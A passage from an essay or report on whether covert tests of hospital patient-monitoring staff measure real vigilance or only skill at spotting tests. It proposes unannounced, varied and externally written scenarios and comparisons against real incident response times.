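These tests may measure how good staff are at being tested, rather than at monitoring. Staff can learn what planted cases look like, managers can rehearse their teams before exercises, and both may try to protect a score that inspectors see. The nuclear indicator and the airport scores give this concern some support. The commission itself worried about rehearsed teams, and airport screeners found fewer threats in covert tests than their projection scores suggested.

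Rehearsal is useful, which partly answers the objection. A nurse in charge who has suspended the score in four exercises will probably do it faster at 3 a.m. than one who has only read the procedure. The objection is stronger against using test results as proof of safety, and for that purpose the hospital has to make the tests harder to rehearse. It can vary the faults, hold some tests without notice, rotate the participants and have outsiders write some of the scenarios. When nearly everyone passes, it should replace the easiest cases, as Buser and colleagues advise airports to do once the average score approaches 90%.

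Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their test results, which gives screeners a reason to learn the test. The hospital would do better to use the results to repair the monitoring, and to question a year without a failed test as it would a year without an alert. It can also compare the tests with real incidents. If unannounced test alerts take a median of 19 minutes and real ones take an hour, the tests are too easy or staff have learned to recognise them.
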